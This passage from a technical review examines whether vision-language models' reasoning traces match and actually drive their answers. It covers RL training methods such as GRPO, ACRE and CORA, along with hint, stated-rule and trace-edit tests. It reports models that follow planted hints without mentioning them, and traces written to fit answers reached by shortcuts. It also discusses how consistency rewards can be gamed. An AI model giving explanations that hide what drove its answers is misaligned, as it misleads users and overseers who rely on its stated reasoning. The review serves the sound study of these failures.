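The mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the responses to the same question. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in a response, including the trace, and a negative one lowers it. The reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a small amount for correct formatting.

Suppose a model answers the restaurant question eight times. Five responses end with the right answer, but two of them contain a faulty trace, in which the food is cold. The other three end with a wrong answer, although one contains a correct trace, in which [person1] is late. The five right responses each get an advantage of about 0.77, so training reinforces the two faulty traces as strongly as the three good ones. The three wrong responses each get about −1.29, so training suppresses the correct trace along with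 the other two.

In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds of mismatch in Video-R1-7B, an open model trained with GRPO. They used MMVU, a benchmark of expert-level questions about videos. The model gave a wrong answer after sound reasoning in 18.4% of cases and a right answer after flawed reasoning in 2.5%.

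The first figure is surprisingly high. Video-R1-7B scored 62.9% on MMVU, so the figure implies that about half of its wrong answers followed sound reasoning. If every answer had matched its trace, the model's accuracy would have been about 79%, higher than the 75.4% that *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) lists for GPT-4o. That is hard to believe of a model with seven billion parameters, so some flawed traces may have been counted as sound.

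Reinforcement learning that rewards accuracy can still favour good traces. If a good trace makes the right answer more likely, responses with good traces receive higher rewards on average. This effect disappears when the model can get the answer straight from the picture. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) made five open models skip their reasoning on five sets of mostly spatial questions. Accuracy never fell by more than 2.3 points, and it rose in 12 of the 25 comparisons. On questions like these, rewarding accuracy does little to keep a model's traces sound.

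### Mismatches during training

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, measured how much of a gain in accuracy comes from correct answers that the reasoning trace supports. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. A judge model extracted each trace's conclusion and compared it with the final answer. The last column of the table counts an item only if the answer is right and the trace agrees with it.

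| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a consistent trace |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Reward for the answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Plus a score for each reasoning step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Plus a score for each whole trace | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Plus a ranking of the traces | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but the share of right answers with inconsistent traces also rose by 4.5 points, from 1.7% to 6.2%. Right answers supported by the model's stated reasoning therefore became hardly more common. The share of all responses with inconsistent traces, whether right or wrong, grew from 6% at step 60 of training to 19% at step 140. Right answers with inconsistent traces also became more common in a smaller model with three billion parameters.

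Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, found the problem on a larger scale. They collected about 719,000 responses from four Qwen models at early, middle and late stages of training and had GPT-5 compare each reasoning trace with its answer. Mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common. When the two differed, the final answer was right more often than the trace's conclusion, which suggests that the models had another way of reaching the answer.

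The smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, is an extreme case. After ordinary training, every one of its traces on PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles, was inconsistent with its answer, according to the judge. With CORA, the training method that Cao and colleagues propose, its accuracy rose from 51.1% to 63.4%, but 99.9% of its traces were still inconsistent, so the improvement did not come from the written reasoning.

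Cao and colleagues also count a response as inconsistent if the judge can't find an answer in the trace, so some of these mismatches are not contradictions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the mathematics benchmark MathVision, their main results give an inconsistency rate of 15.8%, but a later breakdown of the same benchmark adds up to 60.7%. Nearly all the responses counted in the larger figure have wrong answers. Many of them may have been incomplete, since the training on mathematics limited responses to 512 tokens.

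Zhao and colleagues ran their own training on spatial and counting questions, also with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Consistency generally fell as accuracy rose, even when they added geometry problems, which often require explicit reasoning. Runs with different random starting points sometimes differed more than runs with different training data, so small differences between methods in this field need cautious treatment.

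### ACRE's two tests

Huang and colleagues propose a training method, Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning (ACRE), and two tests of consistency. In the first, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the reasoning trace and the final answer agree.

The second test is for multiple-choice questions. It keeps the trace fixed, shuffles the answer options and asks the model to answer again. The score is the share of items for which

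$$M(x, q, t) = M(x, S(q), t)$$

where $M$ is the model's answer, $x$ the picture or video, $q$ the question with its options, $t$ the trace and $S$ the shuffling. If the reasoning supports "late for dinner", the model should pick that option wherever it appears in the list.

All three models in the table started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and received the same supervised training on written traces. Two then received reinforcement learning on the same 9,200 questions, one with ordinary GRPO and one with ACRE.

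| Training | Agreement, MathVista | Agreement, MMVU | Stable after shuffling, TempCompass | Stable after shuffling, MMVU | Stable after shuffling, VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 85.2 | 82.3 | 5.9 | 31.4 | 12.5 |
| With GRPO | 81.3 | 79.7 | 10.4 | 49.8 | 25.6 |
| With ACRE | 87.5 | 82.8 | 17.3 | 74.6 | 29.6 |

The tests give conflicting results for ordinary reinforcement learning. GRPO lowered agreement by 2.6 points on MMVU but raised stability by 18.4. ACRE's agreement on MMVU is only half a point above the supervised model's, so it mostly restored what GRPO had lost. Human experts checked 50 responses from each model on MMVU and found 86%, 82% and 86% consistent, a difference of only two responses.

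A model can fail the shuffle test simply because its trace names the answer by letter, even if its answer depends entirely on the trace. Huang and colleagues note that supervised traces often end with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". If "late for dinner" moves from C to A, a model that follows such a trace exactly will pick whatever is now at C.

A model will also pass if it ignores its trace and works out the answer from the video both times. A higher score could therefore mean that the model follows the content of its reasoning, that it has stopped writing option letters in its traces, or that it relies less on the traces. Replacing each letter in a trace with the text of the option before shuffling would remove the problem with letters, but a model that ignores its trace would still pass.

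Copying letters can't fully explain the lowest scores. With four options in random order, a model that always repeated the old letter would pass about a quarter of the time. The supervised model passed only 5.9% of the time on TempCompass and 12.5% on VideoMME. Perhaps the shuffling never left an option in its old place, or some of the second answers were unusable.

### ACRE's reward

ACRE uses the shuffle test during training. After each response, the model answers again with the same trace and shuffled options, and the two answers together determine a bonus added to the usual reward.

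| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 0 |

A sound reasoning trace that ended in the wrong answer can now receive most of the bonus if it leads to the right answer after shuffling. This addresses the more common of the two mismatches in Video-R1-7B.

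The penalty for a right answer that changes after shuffling is 0.1, but GRPO can magnify it. Suppose all eight responses to a question are right and half are stable. If a right answer earns a basic reward of 1, the totals are 2 and 1.9. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the stable responses get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. When some of the answers are wrong, the 0.1 penalty has little effect.

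ACRE scored 65.6% on MMVU, compared with 60.8% for GRPO. Its average gain was 2.2 points on the three video benchmarks and 1.5 on two mathematics benchmarks. In a comparison using only the video questions, training took about 24% longer because the model answers each question twice, though it writes its reasoning only once.

A test of the bonus values suggests that consistency explains only part of this gain. When Huang and colleagues raised the 0.9 to 1, a right answer that changed after shuffling earned as much as a stable one. Accuracy on MMVU was still 64.5%, preserving 3.7 of the 4.8 points that ACRE gained over GRPO. Much of the benefit may come from giving partial credit to responses whose first answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues also chose the bonus values based on MMVU scores, so the gain on that benchmark is probably somewhat overstated.

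### Asking how well a trace predicts the answer

Chen and colleagues' method, GRPO-CARE, does not require a second answer. They tested it by having models choose the next action in first-person videos of everyday tasks. A model trained with ordinary GRPO might write that the next step is to move the ball to the golf tee and then answer "hit ball with club". GPT-4.1 rated only 57.9% of this model's reasoning traces as sufficient support for its answers.

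GRPO-CARE awards a bonus in three steps:

1. It keeps the responses with right answers.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model receives the video, the question and the trace, and computes how probable the answer is. Probabilities above 0.95 count as 0.95.
3. A response earns an extra 0.5 if this probability is no more than 0.01 below the average for the right responses to the same question.

The copy also has the video, so it might assign an answer a high probability whatever the trace contains. Comparing responses to the same question partly solves this, because they all share the same video. But a trace that states the answer at the end will also make that answer very probable, so the bonus rewards the leaking that Hase and colleagues found in written rationales.

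GRPO-CARE also drops GRPO's KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from its original version. The table separates the two changes. In the last row, the bonus instead depends on whether the copy, given the trace, generates the right answer itself.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar tasks | Accuracy, new tasks and places | Consistent traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
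| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |
| Bonus if the copy generates the right answer | 55.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |

Dropping the penalty alone accounts for about half of the gain in consistency and more than two thirds of the gain in accuracy on new tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty mostly restricts the traces, which are much longer than the answers. The most consistent model in the table is less accurate than GRPO-CARE on both kinds of task, so more consistent models aren't always more accurate.

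Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, study a task in which a model has to draw a box around an object that serves some purpose, such as something to sit on. With a reward for the box alone, a model could draw a correct box around a pair of scissors while its trace described a knife. Their method, Rita, adds two rewards. The first, $R_{\text{think}}$, is the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of the correct answer after its own trace. The second is

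$$R_{\text{cons}} = (\text{IoU} - 0.1) \times R_{\text{think}}$$

IoU measures how well the predicted box overlaps the correct one, from 0 to 1. When $R_{\text{think}}$ is 0.8, the reward is 0.48 for a box with an IoU of 0.7 and −0.08 for a box that misses completely.

The second reward did not help by itself. On ordinary requests, the share of traces naming the right object fell from 83.7% to 83.1%, whereas it rose to 85.1% with the first reward alone and 86.6% with both. Tying a trace to the answer seems to help only if something also improves the trace.

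In Rita, the trace is more likely to name the right object when the box is correct. The smaller version drew 67.9% of the boxes correctly on ordinary requests, and in 63.7% of cases both the box and the named object were right. If these figures come from the same model, the trace named the right object 94% of the time with a correct box and 71% of the time with a wrong one. VCR systems pick the right rationale almost equally often whether their answer is right or wrong. The difference in Rita would be expected if the box often depends on the trace, since a model that reasons about the wrong object will usually draw the wrong box. But hard pictures could also cause errors in both.

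### Using a judge as part of the reward

A more direct method is to have a second model grade the traces. CORA uses a small classifier, trained on about 90,000 examples labeled by GPT-5, to estimate the probability that a trace supports its answer. The classifier was right on 87% of new examples, but only 81% of mathematics examples.

CORA computes separate advantages for right answers and for consistency before combining them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reduced inconsistency on PuzzleVQA from 16.3% to 3.4%, while accuracy rose by half a percentage point. Across four models and five benchmarks, inconsistency fell in 17 of the 20 cases.

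When Cao and colleagues instead added the two rewards together first, inconsistency on PuzzleVQA fell to 0.55%, but accuracy dropped below that of ordinary GRPO. They explain that late in training, most responses to a question tend to be equally right or wrong, so differences in consistency dominate the advantage. The model then learns mainly to make its traces and answers match.

Jia and colleagues avoid this by ranking only the responses with right answers. A judge model compares the $n$ right responses to a question, and each gets a score of

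$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i}{n-1}$$

where $b_i$ is the number of responses ranked below it and $c_i$ the number tied with it. The method then subtracts the average score. With four right responses, one clearly best, two tied and one worst, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the adjustments to the reward are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Even the worst right response therefore earns more than a wrong answer, which gets nothing.

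This gave the best results in the researchers' comparison, with 54.7% of answers both right and consistent. When they repeated the judging four times, the rewards also varied less when the judge ranked the traces (variance 0.016) than when it scored each one separately (0.026).

The judge in this method isn't given the image, so it can't check whether a trace describes it accurately. This is a serious gap. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista to misperceiving the image. After such a mistake, the rest of the trace can be logical and agree with a wrong answer.

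Zhao and colleagues tried a stricter rule that gave credit for a right answer only if the trace agreed with it. This preserved consistency. But when they also added true and false hints to the training questions, to teach the model which ones to trust, the model tended to follow the helpful hints instead. A model can get full marks for both accuracy and consistency by repeating a true hint and answering accordingly, without looking at the picture.

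### Do newer models still contradict themselves?

Clear contradictions between the trace and the final answer seem to be uncommon in most recent open models. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) examined 24,451 responses from ten of these models, as part of an experiment that planted a false statement at the start of each trace. In 742 responses, the trace reached the false answer but the final answer was right, and in 22 the reverse happened, for a combined rate of about 3%. The rate was much higher for MiMo-VL-7B (12.0%) and InternVL3.5-8B (8.1%).

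This count isn't comparable with the earlier ones because it covers only questions the models could answer without the false statement, and it includes only switches between the right answer and the one the statement implied. Still, it suggests that the mismatch depends on a model's training and isn't built into its design.

Zhao and colleagues found that the traces of four commercial models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) also agreed with their answers considerably more often than those of the open models. But OpenAI doesn't release its models' raw reasoning, so the traces from o3 and o4-mini were presumably written for the user after private reasoning. If so, the models may have reached their answers before writing the visible traces, which would make agreement easy.

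### Learning from a teacher's written reasoning

Many models first learn to write reasoning traces by imitating text from another model, the teacher, so some of the patterns in their traces come from it. This is also knowledge distillation, but in ARC the student is not trained on text from the teacher.

Two methods from 2023, both for language models without images, show how much the training objective matters. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues had a large model write rationales and trained a small one on two separate tasks, giving the answer and writing the rationale. The loss is

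$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$$

The small model saves time because it doesn't have to write a rationale when it is used. Learning to write rationales improved its answers, but nothing in the loss makes its answers and rationales agree. It therefore has the same split as VCR, but within a single network, and its design is much like the one that did worst in the comparison by Hase and colleagues.

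*SCOTT*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, has the student write the rationale before the answer and adds counterfactual training. The teacher also writes rationales for wrong answers, and the student is trained to give the wrong answer that each one supports. For a question $q$ with a gold answer $a$ and rationale $r$, and a wrong answer $a'$ with rationale $r'$, training raises both $P(a \mid q, r)$ and $P(a' \mid q, r')$. A student that ignored the rationale would give the same answer both times and miss one of the two targets. The trained models followed their rationales more closely, with similar accuracy.

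This objective makes the answer depend on the rationale, which none of the consistency rewards above does directly. Its drawback is that the student also learns to follow bad reasoning. A visual model could then base its answer on a false sentence in its trace even when the picture contradicts it.

Methods for images and video mostly train on distilled traces before reinforcement learning. The usual filter keeps a teacher's trace if its final answer is right. This removes many bad traces but keeps any that reach the right answer for the wrong reason.

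Following the recipe of an earlier system, UniVG-R1, Sun and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on filtered traces from one with 72 billion, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for the box. Among the boxes that this second stage newly corrected, 15.8% came with a trace about a different object. That was 2.4 times the rate before reinforcement learning, which works out at about 6.6%. Newly corrected boxes are probably harder cases, so the increase may not be entirely due to the reward, but training on filtered traces first evidently didn't prevent it.

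Training a model to imitate written reasoning has its own problems. The supervised model in the study by Chen and colleagues learned from filtered traces written by two Qwen models. It described a ball being hit from a tee when this did not happen in the video, and it was 6.1 points less accurate than the GRPO model on familiar tasks. The option letters at the end of traces, which spoil ACRE's shuffle test, also came from supervised training.

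*Genesis* (2026) applies something like SCOTT's counterfactual idea to pictures. It uses image generators to edit a photograph so that the right answer to a question changes, for example by adding or removing an object. It then produces further versions of the edited picture with different lighting or backgrounds but the same answer. Each comes with a four-step trace that describes the scene, identifies the important details, reasons about them and gives the answer. Reinforcement learning also rewards each step for validity, completeness and consistency.

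SCOTT changes the rationale and trains the model to base its answer on the new rationale, whereas Genesis changes the picture and trains the model to match both its trace and its answer to the new picture. Genesis's training encourages the model to use the picture, but it doesn't guarantee a link between the trace and the answer, because the model could still get the new answer from the edited picture and write a suitable trace separately.

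### When the answer is settled first

A model's answer may in effect be fixed before the trace begins. In the restaurant example, the model could get "late" from the expensive watch and then write about the empty chair. A judge would find the trace consistent, the answer would survive shuffling, the trace would make the answer highly probable, and the response might well rank first. None of these checks would detect that the answer came from the watch.

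Rewards for agreement could even make this more common. The easiest way to earn them is to write a trace that leads clearly to the answer the model would have given anyway. If the training also rewards right answers, a model that already gets them from a shortcut can earn both rewards by changing only the trace.

Agreement and faithfulness can also diverge when a method corrects the answer after the trace is written. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) addresses cases where a misleading trace leads to a wrong answer although the picture supports another one. Its method leaves the trace unchanged and shifts the network's attention from the text to the picture just before the answer. If this works, the user gets a better answer, but the trace still supports a different one.

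A contradiction between trace and answer is good evidence that the trace's conclusion did not determine the answer, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it did. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, explaining that "faithfulness" in their paper means only that the answer matches the trace, not that the trace reflects the model's internal decision. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the trace, or whatever else they suspect determined the answer, and see how the model responds.

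## How is faithfulness tested in current vision-language models, and what do the tests find?

Most faithfulness tests change parts of the model's material, such as the picture, the question or the reasoning trace, and record the effect on the answer and the explanation. Others compare a model's choices with a rule it has stated, or estimate which words and parts of the picture influenced each output. Researchers have developed nearly all of these tests for models that write text, so a VCR system made of two multiple-choice models needs different versions.

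### Planting a hint

A cue test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question without any hint.
2. The researcher adds a hint that points to a wrong option and asks again. In the restaurant example, this could be a mark on the picture, or a sentence suggesting that the food is cold.
3. If the model switches to that option, the researcher checks whether its explanation mentions the hint.

If a model switches its answer when given a hint but doesn't mention the hint in its explanation, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer. If the model doesn't switch, the test gives no information about its explanation.

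*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on the colours of polygons and recoloured photographs from the COCO collection. Marks on the picture pointed to a wrong option, either alone or together with a written suggestion. The table covers only questions that a model had answered correctly without hints. An error means choosing the hinted option, and an error is silent if the explanation mentions no hint.

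| Model and task | Questions | Errors, marks only | Silent | Errors, marks and text | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, polygons | 50 | 44 | 40 | 49 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, polygons | 48 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, polygons | 33 | 31 | 4 | 33 | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B, polygons | 18 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, photographs | 68 | 19 | 19 | 57 | 49 or 50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, photographs | 45 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
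| InternVL3.5-8B, photographs | 41 | 12 | 12 | 27 | 14 |
| Gemma3-4B, photographs | 26 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 23 |

For Qwen2.5-VL on polygons, adding the written suggestion cut silent errors from 40 to 6, but total errors rose from 44 to 49. Counting only silent errors would make the model seem to have improved. Asking the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any hints had a similar effect. On 40 polygon questions, silent errors fell from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the hinted option 39 times.

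Explanations can also mention one hint and omit the other. Of the 49 errors made with both hints present, 35 had explanations that mentioned only the text, and eight had explanations that mentioned the marks. The marks alone had caused 44 errors, so they probably also influenced many of the answers whose explanations mentioned only the text.

Commercial models varied widely. When given both hints, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna followed them on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them, but it followed them on none of 48 questions about photographs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned them every time. These samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that how often a model follows hints without mentioning them on one task is a poor guide to how often it will on another.

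A model may also fail to mention a hint because it never represented the hint as advice. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raise this objection to cue tests in general. It applies especially to marks on a picture, which can change a model's output without being represented that way. Mentioning the hint also doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is true.

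### Can an explanation be faithful without naming the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A hint that the food is cold might lead a model to write about an untouched plate, and that reasoning might then produce the answer. The explanation would omit the hint but still describe part of what led to the answer.

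Zaman and Srivastava tested this on language models without images. When three small models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of their reasoning traces didn't mention the hint and so were unfaithful by the usual standard. They then replaced each of these traces with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one, so some of the traces had affected the answer. But in most settings, the majority of answers stayed the same.

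Their more informative test separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces that the model writes for each. With $p$ for the probability of the hinted answer,

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\big]$$

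The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the old trace is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the old trace is replaced with one written under the hint's influence. If the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the new trace, 45% with only the hint and 40% with only the new trace, the direct effect is 35 points and the indirect effect is 30.

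When the hint was a suggestion from a Stanford professor, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. This is good evidence that such traces are not always written to justify an already settled answer. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning in them affects the answer, because a trace that ends by stating the hinted answer would also raise that answer's probability.

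Zaman and Srivastava also drew 128 responses per question and estimated how often at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. For Gemma 3, the figure approached 90% with 16 responses. They take this to mean that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out for brevity. However, a model that mentions the hint in only 10% of its responses would still mention it at least once in 16 responses about 81% of the time, and a user normally sees only one response. Two subtler kinds of hint rarely appeared in the traces, however many responses the model gave.

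The reply shows that a trace isn't necessarily false because it leaves out a planted suggestion, but the omission can still be harmful. A reader told that the food is cold because the plate is untouched would want to know that a planted suggestion had directed the model's attention to the plate.

### Asking for a rule and checking it

In a stated-rule test, the researcher asks the model how it will decide a certain kind of case, gives it such cases, and counts how often its decisions follow the rule. This avoids planting anything. *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) used this test with line drawings in which between 0% and 100% of an object was coloured. For example, each model stated what share of an object must be red before it would call the object red. A model that said 50% should call a 40% red apple "white" and a 60% red apple "red".

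Unlike ordinary questions, this test separates faithfulness from accuracy, because no answer is objectively right for a half-coloured apple. The full dataset has about 20,000 images, made from drawings of 220 objects and 25 abstract shapes. Some objects have their usual colour, such as a red ant, and others an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry.

On objects with a familiar colour, GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases. In one response, it stated a threshold of 50%, described an apple as predominantly white and then answered "red". Qwen3.5-9B followed its rule only about 20% of the time in its worst cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 did better, so newer and stronger models may well do better still. All five models followed their rules 5 to 32 percentage points less often for objects than for shapes with a similar amount of colour.

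Knowledge of what objects usually look like seems to cause much of this. Four of the five models named a colour for 15–25% of the objects that had no colour, but they didn't do this with shapes. Errors in perception can't explain GPT-5-mini's results, because its estimates of how much of each drawing was coloured were close to the true figures.

Nemitz and colleagues also tested 173 people, who each judged 90 drawings. People who stated a threshold before seeing the drawings chose 60% on average but started using the colour word at about 33%. For people who stated it afterwards, the figures were 52% and 26%. When half of an object was coloured, people followed their stated rules only about 30% of the time.

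The paper nevertheless concludes that people are faithful to their rules but overestimate how much colour they see. This is too generous to people, because the earlier research the paper cites found overestimates of 10–20%, less than the gap between 60% and 33%. People followed thresholds worked out from their own judgements more than 80% of the time, but those thresholds were chosen to fit the judgements. A better-supported difference between people and models is that people treated familiar objects and abstract shapes alike.

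When a model breaks its rule, something else determined the decision, but the test doesn't identify what. The rules also changed with the picture. Qwen3.5-9B's average threshold rose from 30% for uncoloured objects to over 60% for fully coloured ones, which suggests that it produced a new rule for each drawing rather than reporting a fixed one. A model that follows its rule passes the test, although it could have reached the same decisions another way.

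### What it means for reasoning to produce an action

A trace edit changes the reasoning itself and checks whether the answer follows. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a strict definition of what the test is looking for. They study models that drive a car. From a camera image $o$, the model writes a series of steps $z_1$ to $z_K$, which describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre and name it, and then produces an action $a$, the path that the car should take. The trace is faithful if, for any step $k$ and any replacement text $s$,

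$$P\big(a \mid \text{step } k \text{ set to } s;\ o, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}\big) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid s)\, P\big(a \mid \text{last step of } r\big)$$

The left side is the probability of an action after someone overwrites step $k$. On the right, $r$ ranges over the ways the trace could continue from $s$ to its end. The model writes the remaining steps from the replacement and acts on the last one. The image and the earlier steps don't appear on the right, so they must have no influence after the overwrite. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the image clearly calls for going straight.

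This definition is stricter than most people would want. A model that notices a false step, checks the image again and corrects itself would fail, though it would be a safer driver. The definition is still useful for describing a trace that alone determines the action, because it shows what agreement leaves out. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful trace in this sense must be consistent from step to step, assuming a perfect judge of consistency. But a consistent trace isn't always faithful, because a model can write consistent steps while computing the action directly from the image.

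They then trained a driving model with a reward for consistency. On held-out drives in Germany, 61.4% of its responses were consistent at every step, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but its path error was about 4% larger. They also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model named the hazard and responded suitably in five of them (7.6%). They describe this as 1.6 times the rate of an existing driving model, but with so few scenes, the difference is only five successes instead of three.

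### Changing one detail in the trace

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, ran a trace-edit test on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, which answer questions about X-rays and other scans.

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side of the body or whether a mass is present, and states which answer the new text implies.
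3. The model receives the edited text with the same image and question and answers again.
4. The test counts how often the answer changes to the implied one.

A model could follow the edited text because its answers depend on its reasoning, or because it follows any text it is given. To distinguish these explanations, Bhowal and colleagues presented the same edits in several ways. Some prompts presented the edited text as evidence from a named source. Others placed it in the model's reasoning trace, so that the model continued as if it had written the text itself. The table gives the percentage of yes-or-no and similar questions on which the model gave the answer that the edited text implied.

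| How the model receives the edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence, with an instruction to trust it | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| As evidence, without that instruction | 34.3 | 46.9 |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 24.2 | 46.1 |
| As a medical student's note | 24.0 | 42.5 |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 16.0 | 45.9 |
| In the trace itself | 73.5 | 61.6 |

Removing the instruction to trust the text lowered MedGemma's compliance rate in the first row by nine points, or about a sixth, but had no such effect on LLaVA-Med. LLaVA-Med adopted the edit 73.5% of the time when the text was in its trace, but only 16.0% when a prompt described the same text as the model's own. The model can discount a prompt's claim that it wrote the text, whereas it simply continues from text in its trace. The last row is closest to normal use, in which a model answers straight after its own reasoning.

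Rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical content altered at most 3.3% of answers, so changes in wording alone don't explain the effect. Replacing the scan with a grey square made both models change their answers more often, MedGemma by 12.4 points and LLaVA-Med by 2.4, so the scan had evidently kept some of the edits from changing the answer.

But the models may have been repeating a conclusion already stated in the trace rather than reasoning towards one. LLaVA-Med's traces averaged fewer than 11 words. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, a trace saying that it appears enlarged already contains the answer. When the trace was edited, LLaVA-Med's answers followed 86.0% of changes to whether something was present, but only 17.2% of changes to left or right. Before the edits, it answered only 57.2% of yes-or-no questions correctly, so it may have extracted little information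 from the image that could counter the text.

A control by Rahimiakbar and colleagues supports this worry. They took 50 photograph questions with misleading hints and replaced the start of Qwen2.5-VL's response:

| Text supplied before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The trace written with the hints | 3 |
| A trace written without hints | 30 |
| Only the answer given without hints | 38 |
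| The trace written without hints, minus anything identifying the answer | 1 |

The answer alone worked better than the full reasoning, and the reasoning with the answer removed hardly worked at all. This shows that an answer can depend heavily on a reasoning trace without depending on the reasons in it. The test doesn't rule out that detailed visual reasoning could be useful, because much of the text left after the removal was generic.

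An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* points out that adding mistakes to a trace is a fair test only if the model needs the trace to answer correctly. If someone edits a restaurant trace to say the chair is occupied, a model that rechecks the picture will rightly keep its answer.

### Changing the evidence that a rationale cites

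Researchers can edit the part of the picture that a rationale mentions instead of editing the rationale itself. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, did this for models that judge whether an image makes a persuasive case for a message. For the message "Make coffee at home", a model called an image of a kitchen persuasive because it showed a coffee machine, but human raters did not find the image persuasive. Lee and colleagues found that models often treat anything related to the message as proof that an image is persuasive, much as a VCR model can choose an option because the option shares words with the question.

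Their sensitivity test works as follows. GPT-5 turns the model's rationale into an editing instruction that weakens the evidence it cites, and an image generator makes the edit. The original model then judges the new image. With $\hat{y}$ for its first decision, $m$ for the message, and $I$ and $I'$ for the two images, the test computes

$$\Delta = \log P(\hat{y} \mid I, m) - \log P(\hat{y} \mid I', m)$$

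A positive value counts as a pass, because the model has become less confident in its decision. Human reviewers judged that about 75% of the edits had the intended effect.

Lee and colleagues compared four base models with versions trained on rationales from larger models. On average, that training raised the share of rationales supported by the image from 61.5% to 79.3% and made decisions agree with rationales about nine percentage points more often. But average sensitivity was highest in the base models. Lee and colleagues suggest that the trained models had learned to cite many details, including some that hardly affected their decisions. Training can therefore make rationales more accurate about the image and more consistent with the decision, but less informative about what influenced it.

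Passing the test still doesn't show that the model used the rationale, because the edit removes something from the picture, and a model that decided from the picture alone could respond the same way. The test also counts any drop in confidence, however small, although the researchers checked that random edits didn't produce the same results.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach for text-only models by building a new input from the model's stated reason. In one example, a model had to pick which of two sentences makes no sense. It picked a sentence about addicts being addicted to chocolate milk and gave the reason "chocolate milk is not addictive". When the researchers replaced the other sentence with that reason, the model picked the reason as the one that makes no sense. The model is therefore unlikely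 to have based its first answer on that reason.

### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Tests that edit the input are hard to score when answers are free text. In one such test, adding a phrase to a question about a horse changed the answer from "on the sidewalk" to the more accurate "city intersection", and it's unclear whether that counts as a different answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, report that on open questions these tests tend to find either 0% or 100% of explanations consistent.

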